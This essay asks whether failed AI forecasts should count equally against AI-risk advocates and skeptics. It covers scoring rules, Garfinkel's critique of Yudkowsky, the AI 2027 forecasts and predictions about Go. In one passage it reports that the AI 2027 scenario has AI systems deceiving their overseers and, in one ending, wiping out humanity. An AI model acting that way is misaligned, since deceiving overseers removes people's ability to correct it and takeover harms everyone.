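# Do wrong predictions count equally against AI-risk skeptics and AI-risk advocates?

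## What it means to trust a forecaster less after a wrong prediction

People have made predictions about artificial intelligence since the field began, and many were wrong. Some forecasters expected machines with human abilities by dates that have long passed. Others said a task would take computers decades, shortly before a computer did it. AI-risk advocates argue that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Risk skeptics think that chance is very small. Each camp says the other's present judgment deserves less weight because of its past wrong predictions.

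People often argue about this by trading examples of wrong predictions. One person cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known AI-risk advocates, who in 2001 expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human abilities by 2020 at the latest, and "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts this among Yudkowsky's clear misses. The other person answers with Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, who said in 1997 that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Google's program AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016. Hut then told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

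This reply doesn't work because Hut was talking about a board game and took no position on whether AI would be dangerous, so his mistake is little evidence about risk skeptics. Yudkowsky's 2001 date was not a claim about danger either. Both men misjudged how fast AI would progress, in opposite directions.

*On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023) describes a real dispute of this kind. By its account, in December 2023 some AI-risk advocates were mocking Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, for having told Yudkowsky in 2009 that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. Aaronson admitted the error, but added that Yudkowsky had not foreseen how progress would happen. It came from making neural networks larger, while Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI. The critics also disliked Aaronson's estimate of about 2%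 for the classic scenario in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity. But the 2009 remark was about timing and the 2% is about danger, so using the earlier mistake to cast doubt on the 2% requires a further argument.

### Speed and danger

How fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be are separate questions, and people hold all four combinations of answers. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That estimate makes sense only if very capable AI may come soon and may be deadly. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecasts a "Singularity" around 2045, has long expected rapid progress and looks forward to most of what it will bring.

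Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, expects slow AI progress and little danger. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean report *AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction* (Park, 2026). He also argued that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight.

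Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the usual example of someone who expects both slow progress and serious danger. Marcus (2026), in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do whatever people can do) is two or three years off, and says such timelines "don't even pass the sniff test". In the same essay, he calls for much more work on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years would not be long. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported that Marcus warned in October 2026 that AI would cause deaths and that self-regulation would not prevent them.

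Marcus is clearly a skeptic about near-term AGI, but his view of AI's dangers depends on the danger. He tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, yet fears that unreliable AI in military hands could lead to thousands or millions of needless deaths. Anyone who counts his forecasts about language models among "what the skeptics got wrong" has to say which kind of skeptic they mean. Capability skeptics expect AI progress to be slow or a particular method to hit a limit, while risk skeptics doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, whatever they expect of progress. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey whose title uses the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes the same distinction and uses "AI risk skepticism" only for doubt about the threat.

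One person can also change one of these judgments without changing the other. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later but were as committed to the cause as before. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

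Many people use a forecast about speed as a premise in an argument about danger. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued in the post, which *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one AI improves itself and leaves all others behind, whereas the leading models were clustering at similar levels. LeCun's argument against alarm also rests partly on gradual progress, and that part fails if progress turns out to be sudden. A surprise about speed would not affect his other grounds, such as his claim that good safety standards would make AI safer to build than a jet aircraft.

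### Why anyone looks at records at all

Most people cannot judge a technical dispute by the arguments alone, though that would be better than considering who makes them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two apparent experts contradict each other: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

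In the dispute over AI risk, the first four do not settle much. The arguments depend on claims about machine learning that outsiders cannot check, although an outsider may notice that one debater keeps answering objections and the other does not. Counting the experts on each side helps little because prominent researchers disagree deeply. Goldman also used probabilities to show that a second expert adds no evidence if he would echo the first whether or not the first was right. Credentials do not help when Turing Award winners such as LeCun and Yoshua Bengio disagree. People can dispute motives endlessly. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan said in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that young employees who resign over AI risk know they will attract attention. But many employees of AI companies hold stock options, which give them a reason to play the danger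 down.

Goldman thought track records may be a layperson's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. He pointed out that a claim can be beyond a layperson at one time and obvious to everybody later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. A layperson who sees someone get such things right again and again can infer that this person has some special knowledge, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, it took expertise in 1997 to judge how far off a champion Go program was, but by 2016 anyone could read in a newspaper that one existed.

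Goldman noted that laypeople can seldom find out an expert's record, and that a guesser may get a yes-or-no question right by luck. He meant a record of earlier answers in the same field as the question now in dispute, and it is not obvious that "when will computers win at Go?" and "will advanced AI kill people on a large scale?" belong to one field.

A forecaster's good record can also conflict with a reader's doubts about the reasoning behind it. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in a comment under Aaronson's post that he had reason to doubt some of Kurzweil's predictions because they seemed to rest on little more than the idea that exponential curves continue. But many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions had come true, more than Norvig's own, and over time Norvig leaned toward Kurzweil. The software engineer Dan Luu formed the opposite impression of much the same record.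 In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls a 2022 review of predictions by futurists, including Kurzweil, that found the predictions generally wrong in both outcome and reasoning. A scoring method that does not depend on impressions helps when careful readers disagree this much about one forecaster.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual methods need forecasts stated as probabilities. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster says "80%" about each of a hundred events, about eighty of them should happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. It is also easy to achieve without knowing anything, since someone who says "50%" about every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated.

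The Brier score can grade a single forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana doubts that AI will progress quickly and gives a 10% chance that a program will pass a certain difficult exam within five years. One does, so her score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Ben expects rapid progress and gives a 90% chance that an AI will run a factory without staff within five years. None does, so his score is (0.9 − 0)², which is also 0.81. Errors of the same size get the same score, whether the forecaster expected too much progress or too little.

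One such score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose Ana had given a 10% chance to each of ten events, and one of them happened. She would be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.09, but a critic who looked only at the event that happened would find the same 0.81.

Real forecasts about AI are harder to score because people seldom state a number. Yudkowsky wrote "probably". If a reader takes that to mean 60%, the miss scores 0.36; at 95% it scores 0.90. Hut's "may be a hundred years" is vaguer, and Aaronson's "thousands of years" meant that he had no idea. Predicted dates are also hard to compare. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person "predicts" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while another predicts the year by which it seems almost certain, and they may not mean the same thing by "human-level AI". A partisan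 can make an opponent's record look much worse by reading the opponent's words strictly and an ally's loosely.

### From a score to a discount

A score says how wrong somebody was. To say how much less to trust them takes another step, and the simplest rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Give each forecaster a weight. After each outcome, multiply the weight by the probability that the forecaster had given to what actually happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1:

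new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to what happened

Ana and Ben start with half the weight each. Ana gave the exam pass a 10% chance; suppose Ben gave it 60%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.05 and 0.30, which rescale to about 14% for Ana and 86% for Ben. Ben gave an unstaffed factory a 90% chance, leaving 10% for no such factory, which is what happened. Suppose Ana gave the factory 40%, leaving 60% for its absence. Multiplying and rescaling again returns each of them to half the weight. Counting only the exam would leave Ben with six times Ana's weight, and counting only the factory would reverse that ratio.

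Under this rule, weights are relative, so a mistake that everyone made doesn't change anyone's weight. If Ben had also put the chance of passing the exam at 10%, the pass would not have changed the weights. This matters for the history of AI because, as Aaronson notes, hardly anyone foresaw how far neural networks would go after about 2012. That shared failure is a reason to be less sure of every forecast, but not a reason to prefer one camp.

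Forecasters lose the most weight when they are extremely confident and wrong. A forecaster who gave 1% to something that happened keeps a tenth as much weight as one who gave 10%, though their Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, look fairly close. A forecaster who said "never", and meant 0%, ends with no weight and cannot regain it.

The rule also assumes that whoever predicted the exam and the factory more accurately will do better on the next question. That is reasonable if the next question is about another exam, but it is a much bigger assumption if the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and arithmetic can't justify it.

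Equal discounting requires that one rule of this kind apply to everyone. If two people gave the same probability to what happened, on comparable questions, their present judgments lose weight by the same factor, whichever conclusion they defend. One camp may well have a worse record than the other, but the principle forbids judging them by different standards. People can find it hard to notice when they are doing this. Aaronson came to think that his mistake in 2009 had been to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay much the same.

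Deferring to a forecaster means moving one's own estimate toward theirs because of who they are. Trusting a forecaster less means deferring to them less, but it does not refute their arguments. Garfinkel warns against deferring too much to Yudkowsky but still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments.

People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do with the actual records, and there are four main positions:

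- **Discount advocates more.** The writer Casey Mock, whom Marcus quotes with approval, calls the forecasts of the "doomer community" wrong "nearly without exception", which would justify a heavier discount on that side.
- **Discount skeptics more.** Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, dismissed worries about AI in 2015 and now trusts the people who foresaw its importance "much, much more", though he calls this a "blunt heuristic" and does not claim that they were right about the danger.
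- **Discount both by one rule.** Luu comes close to this in practice, having checked the predictions of futurists and then those of Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry.
- **Ignore the records.** On this view the past forecasts are too few, too vague or too far from the question of danger to say anything useful about it, and only the arguments should count.

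## The case for trusting AI-risk advocates less

Mock's charge that the doomers' forecasts failed "nearly without exception" is too sweeping, but a narrower version is hard to answer. Yudkowsky has made dramatic forecasts about technology since the 1990s. He gave detailed reasons for them, and several went badly wrong in the same direction. He is now making another, with even more confidence. Someone who cannot check his reasoning this time has grounds to suspect that it has the same fault.

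### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, made this argument in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought some people, especially newcomers, were adopting this estimate on Yudkowsky's authority and were more frightened than they needed to be. He collected forecasts by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident, and said he had hand-picked them.

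The oldest prediction dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He expected molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He also expected it to cause human extinction by default, because he thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain. His remedy was to build a superintelligent AI first. As Garfinkel understands it, this reasoning was a substantial part of the case for founding the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute set out to build AGI and only later became known for warning against it.

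Of all the misses, this one comes closest to a failed forecast of danger. Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive soon and lead to human extinction. He was wrong about the date, but the claim about extinction is untested because the technology never came. The episode is therefore good evidence that he set dates too early, and weaker evidence that he overrates danger. His date was also not unusual among enthusiasts. In the same text, he gave 2013 as the current rough guess of Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous.

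Yudkowsky forecast in 2001 that his team would have a transhuman AI by about 2010, though he called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel also cites the technical work that was meant to produce it. In 2001 the Singularity Institute announced Flare, a new programming language, and promised that it would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". In 2005 Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers to implement a theory of AI that he considered much deeper than the one he had published. Garfinkel admits that he has not properly read some of this work, but he knows of no later research that builds on it.

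The failed designs may count against Yudkowsky more than the date he got wrong, which could have been bad luck. A series of designs that led nowhere suggests that he overrated his insight into how to build a mind, and he relies on the same kind of insight now when he is confident that people will fail to make one safe.

### The 2008 debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who is much less worried about AI, on their shared blog. The exchange later became a book. They disagreed about whether AI would arrive in a sudden leap by one small project or through gradual progress by many.

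Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team finds some deep new insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, and it soon overtakes the rest of the world. The team needs little computing power because it relies on those insights instead. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", the knowledge a system has to work with.

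Garfinkel lists the reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that a few insights might be enough:

- A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the recipe for a human mind is short.
- The brain does not look very complicated beside human products such as computer operating systems.
- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky put this down to a small change in the brain's architecture.
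- Natural selection is a simple procedure, yet it produced the human mind.

Garfinkel finds these arguments much too weak for the conclusion. He grants that the genome may limit the code an AI needs to perhaps ten million lines. But a short program may still need an enormous amount of computing power to learn anything, so its length does not show that an AI could be built in a basement.

The size of the leap Yudkowsky expected is also in dispute. Hanson asked about economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude (tenfold, twenty times over) in a week. In his main text, Garfinkel treats Yudkowsky as having accepted this as plausible once an AI had nanotechnology. But in the answer Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, and allowed some years for the AI to reach a critical point. Garfinkel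 replies that ten orders of magnitude would still be an extreme forecast.

AI progress since then has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which counts against the basement part of the forecast. It counts less clearly against the predicted leap, because an AI able to do AI research might still speed up its own development abruptly, even if its makers needed a warehouse of chips to build it. Garfinkel lists the debate among his "somewhat disputable" examples because nobody knows yet how the forecast will turn out, though he thinks it will very likely fail.

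Two more of Garfinkel's examples are about danger itself. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of that time had too many gaps to support such a figure. Most of them assumed a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which many researchers later stopped assuming. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky also relied on "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if it were maximizing a single quantity. The argument is that a very capable AI will be such an agent, and so will pursue some goal relentlessly. Critics such as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answer that the theorem implies little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave.

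Unlike with the missed dates, no event has shown Yudkowsky to be wrong in these two examples, and a reader who finds the arguments sound will not count the examples as mistakes. Including them in his track record would penalize him for disagreeing with Garfinkel.

### What Garfinkel concludes

Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never seemed to take his failed predictions into account. Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but as Garfinkel remembers it, he examined why he had been slow to see the danger of AI, not why he had expected nanotechnology and AI so soon. This matters because people who study their errors are less likely to repeat them. The complaint is somewhat overstated, since Yudkowsky had brought up his 1999 forecasts in a fictional dialogue published the year before and described his younger self as plainly wrong.

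Garfinkel concludes only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He suggests that the average view of all such people is a better guide, though still a poor one, since people who already expect disaster may be more likely to take up the subject. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, objected that pioneers always get some things wrong. But Garfinkel had asked whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight, and had not denied that Yudkowsky was a pioneer.

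Garfinkel accepts that AI poses a serious risk, and anyone who cites his essay as a reason to dismiss that risk is going further than he did. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, as a percentage, and called that "still extremely high". He wrote that AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He also did not claim that his own forecasting record was better than Yudkowsky's.

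### The same test for Hanson

If the basement scenario counts against Yudkowsky, Hanson's side of the debate should face the same test. Hanson praised Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements that a computer could use. Hanson found it plausible, as Lenat argued, that researchers fuss too much over an AI's architecture when it mostly needs content.

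Hanson said in the discussion on Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the debate, that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. A commenter who sided with him asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore such databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Language models later learned in nearly this way. Garfinkel concedes in a footnote that Cyc "now looks like a clear dead end".

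Hanson was right that content would matter enormously but wrong about its form, and Yudkowsky was wrong about computing power. Neither mistake was about how dangerous AI would be. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's views were more reasonable than Hanson's on some other points, and one commenter on Garfinkel's essay would penalize Hanson much more than Yudkowsky. The commenter first cited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, in support, then added a correction saying Christiano thought Hanson had come out ahead on whether progress would be sudden. Garfinkel reasonably favors Hanson on the main question, but the margin is narrower than a list of Yudkowsky's errors alone would suggest.

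### Early dates across the field

The argument against advocates is broader if forecasts of imminent AI have always failed, whoever made them. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. From 95 of these, they extracted a single predicted year for human-level AI. The predicted years often differed by fifty years.

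Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", most of them must be wrong. The interval is also suspiciously convenient, because it is close enough to make the forecaster's work important but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of such a habit. They found no support for a more cynical theory, that people predict AI just in time to save them from their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

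Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than non-experts, does not hold. Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Sotala agreed at once and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between the co-authors about what the data meant (Sotala 2016, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The cluster does not depend on who counts as an expert, since 34 of all 95 predictions (36%) fall in the same range.

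Their more general reason for distrust also holds. People become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive doesn't find out for decades, which is a reason to distrust late dates as much as early ones.

The paper also compared current forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar pattern of intervals. But by 2012, only forecasts of early dates could have failed. A person who said in 1970 that human-level AI was a century away cannot be shown wrong before 2070 unless it arrives sooner, so any list of expired forecasts will make people who predicted early dates look worse than people who predicted late ones.

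Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original sources for Open Philanthropy, a funder then looking into risks from advanced AI, to see whether this history justified trusting AI predictions less in general. He found that the hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that its failures were public knowledge afterwards. Few experts in the following decades expected human-level AI in the medium term, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

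Even at its peak, early optimism about AI was weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald", was unreliable. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists who answered a 1972 survey, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Muehlhauser also warns that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three narrow groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. That makes the collection a poor sample of what experts believed.

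Still, the famous early misses were real, and most came from people who looked forward to AI. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good, a mathematician who expected machines to design better machines in an "explosion" of progress, guessed in 1962 that this would happen in 1978. He thought people would then no longer need to work. By 1970 he had moved the date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

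Forecasters still predict AI advances too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any single human would probably exist around the end of 2025, and none did. Musk is a mixed case, since he runs a company that builds AI and has also warned for years that it could destroy humanity. Simon is a clearer case, because his error about chess was of the same kind as Yudkowsky's about 2010 and nobody would attribute it to fear of AI. Early dates are therefore a reason to give less weight to what anyone who offers them, including an AI optimist, says about when powerful AI will arrive. To justify giving less weight to advocates' warnings of danger, a critic would have to show that advocates miss by more than optimists who made comparable forecasts, and none of these reviews makes that comparison.

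### The AI 2027 forecasts

Yudkowsky's wrong predictions are more than twenty years old, so a fair case needs newer forecasts by other advocates. The fullest record of these comes from a group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. Both warn that companies are not on course to build advanced AI safely.

Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 essay that described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, is a friendly judge because he worked with Kokotajlo on the next forecast. But two of the three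 misses were events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo expected.

That next forecast was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The year was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, though many readers took the title as a flat prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. When a forecast has a long tail, 2027 can be more likely than any other year even though most of the probability falls after it.

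The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the history of both men's median forecasts for AGI. It appeared after several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how much later the forecast had become. The earliest figures in the history are rough reconstructions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
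|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither man began as someone who always expects AI soon. Lifland moved his date earlier in 2022 because he had, in his words, "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of AI ability. After *AI 2027* appeared, both men moved their dates later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* introduced a rebuilt forecasting model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had.

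Unusually, Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

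A critic on the blog Second Thoughts thought the 65% figure was too generous because it relied on measures such as test scores and data-center construction. The authors themselves estimated that "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the work of AI developers, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of them replied that revenue, which has since exceeded the scenario's forecast, is also a sign of real usefulness. The critic had the stronger argument at the time. Uplift drives everything that happens later in the scenario, so a large shortfall there mattered more than a good revenue forecast.

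With more data available by August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. They called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". That section described China's government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, which had apparently not happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. None of the gradings covers the scenario's account of danger, in which AI systems come to deceive the people who oversee them and, in one of its two endings, wipe out humanity.

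The dates had already begun to move earlier again. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it. By August Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027.

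The sharpest change came on November 10, 2026. METR, which measures AI abilities, had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would prefer it, working alone, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given only even odds that it would happen before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and it is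 unclear whether the January medians did too.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast underestimated the speed-up and has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, but did not settle on one.

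*AI 2027* has shifted its dates by years in both directions within twenty months, each time giving the evidence for the change. A critic can fairly object that such dates are a poor basis for anyone's plans. Good's dates for a thinking machine, by contrast, slid later as the years passed, as they would if he had a steady bias toward early dates, and listeners could have corrected for that by adding a decade or two. The revisions to *AI 2027* justify wide uncertainty about any year it gives, but they provide no clear reason to push that year later.

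## The forecasts that Go would take decades

Forecasters have also given dates that were too late, and the usual example is Go. Google announced its program's first important win in *AlphaGo* (2016) and wrote that experts had expected this to take at least ten more years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, still says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the victory came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Whether this description is fair depends on which experts one asks and how firmly they spoke.

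### Why Go resisted the methods that won at chess

Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching. It analyzed some 200 million positions a second, scored them with fairly simple formulas, and chose the move that led to the best score. Neither the searching nor the scoring worked for Go. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) explained that a chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn and a Go player about 200. Four moves therefore lead to about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

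Scoring a position was harder still. A chess program can start by adding up the value of the pieces. In Go all the pieces, called stones, are alike, and a single stone can decide whether a large group survives. Strong players can often tell whether a group is safe without being able to explain how.

### Forecasts of a long wait

Piet Hut's "hundred years" comes from the same article, and he added "maybe even longer". His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair comment on the programs of 1997, but weak evidence of how fast they would improve. Nobody else quoted in the article gave a number of years. Hut was an astrophysicist and said only "may be", yet by March 2016 news coverage was attributing the prediction to "AI experts in the '90s".

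The reporter also wrote in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". In the 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, he no longer thought so. If Go had required something close to human intelligence, a century would not have been a silly guess. Go required much less, so Hut's mistake may have been more about Go than about how long human-level AI would take.

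David Levy's mistake is more instructive because his earlier record was good. In 1968 Levy, then chess champion of Scotland, bet two leading AI researchers £500 that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years. He won the bet. He later predicted, correctly, that a program would first defeat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. But for Go he kept predicting a date around 2035, as he recalls in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*.

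Levy had a good reason for the late date. Go masters could not explain why one position was better than another, so programmers had nothing to write into their programs. DeepMind solved this problem by training its program on the masters' moves, without any explanations. Levy's chess forecasts would have earned him a great deal of trust under any scoring rule, but anyone who therefore trusted his forecast about Go, a closely related subject, would have been wrong by about 19 years.

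### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated Alan Turing's hundredth birthday, and some 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. During a panel discussion, the first person asked when computers would win at Go was Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess.

Thompson began by recalling a computer chess championship around 1980, where someone asked the participants when a machine would beat the world champion. Everyone except Thompson was far too optimistic. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go. The moderator asked the audience for a show of hands on how long Go would take, starting with long waits and coming down ten years at a time. A fair number of people chose ten years. One man raised his hand for less than ten, and people laughed.

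The man said he was thinking of recent progress in areas like facial expression analysis, because Go was not a purely logical problem. "Spoken like a true poker player," the moderator replied. A little over three years later, a computer beat a professional using the kind of neural networks that had done well at recognizing images.

Thompson was right that many people had expected too much of chess programs. But he had predicted 2011 for chess himself, and Deep Blue won in 1997, so his own forecast was 14 years too late. He warned the audience only about the forecasts that had been too early. Nobody can measure how many votes his story changed, but it gave everyone in the room a reason to pick a later date just before they voted. Discounting the optimists for their past mistakes probably helped make the audience's forecasts too late.

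People who later watched the recording doubted that the vote showed as much as it seemed to:

- "Ten years" could mean "in about ten years" or "within ten years". Someone who expected a wait of eight years might have raised a hand at ten and lowered it again when the moderator asked for "less than ten".
- Much of the audience never raised a hand. Some of them may have thought computers would never win, and others may not have wanted to guess in public.
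- Counting down from a high number tends to draw high answers.
- A computer scientist who knows little about Go might reasonably allow for anything up to 90 years, and a raised hand cannot express a range.

These are good reasons not to quote the vote as a careful expert forecast. It still reflects some pessimism, since a prediction of less than ten years was unusual enough to get a laugh.

### Coulom's ten years

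Rémi Coulom knew much more about the subject. He had written Crazy Stone, the top Go program in 2014. It could beat good amateurs, but against a professional it needed a four-stone handicap, meaning four extra stones on the board before play began. A journalist from Wired asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reproduces his answer: "I think maybe ten years. But I do not like to make predictions."

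The journalist warned that even ten years might be too optimistic. Almost all programmers thought computers would win eventually, but many Go players were less sure. Under the extract, one reader predicted "never". Another asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Someone dismissed this as buzzwords, and even the reader who had asked did not expect such a program to match the best existing ones. DeepMind's program combined these techniques with an older search method.

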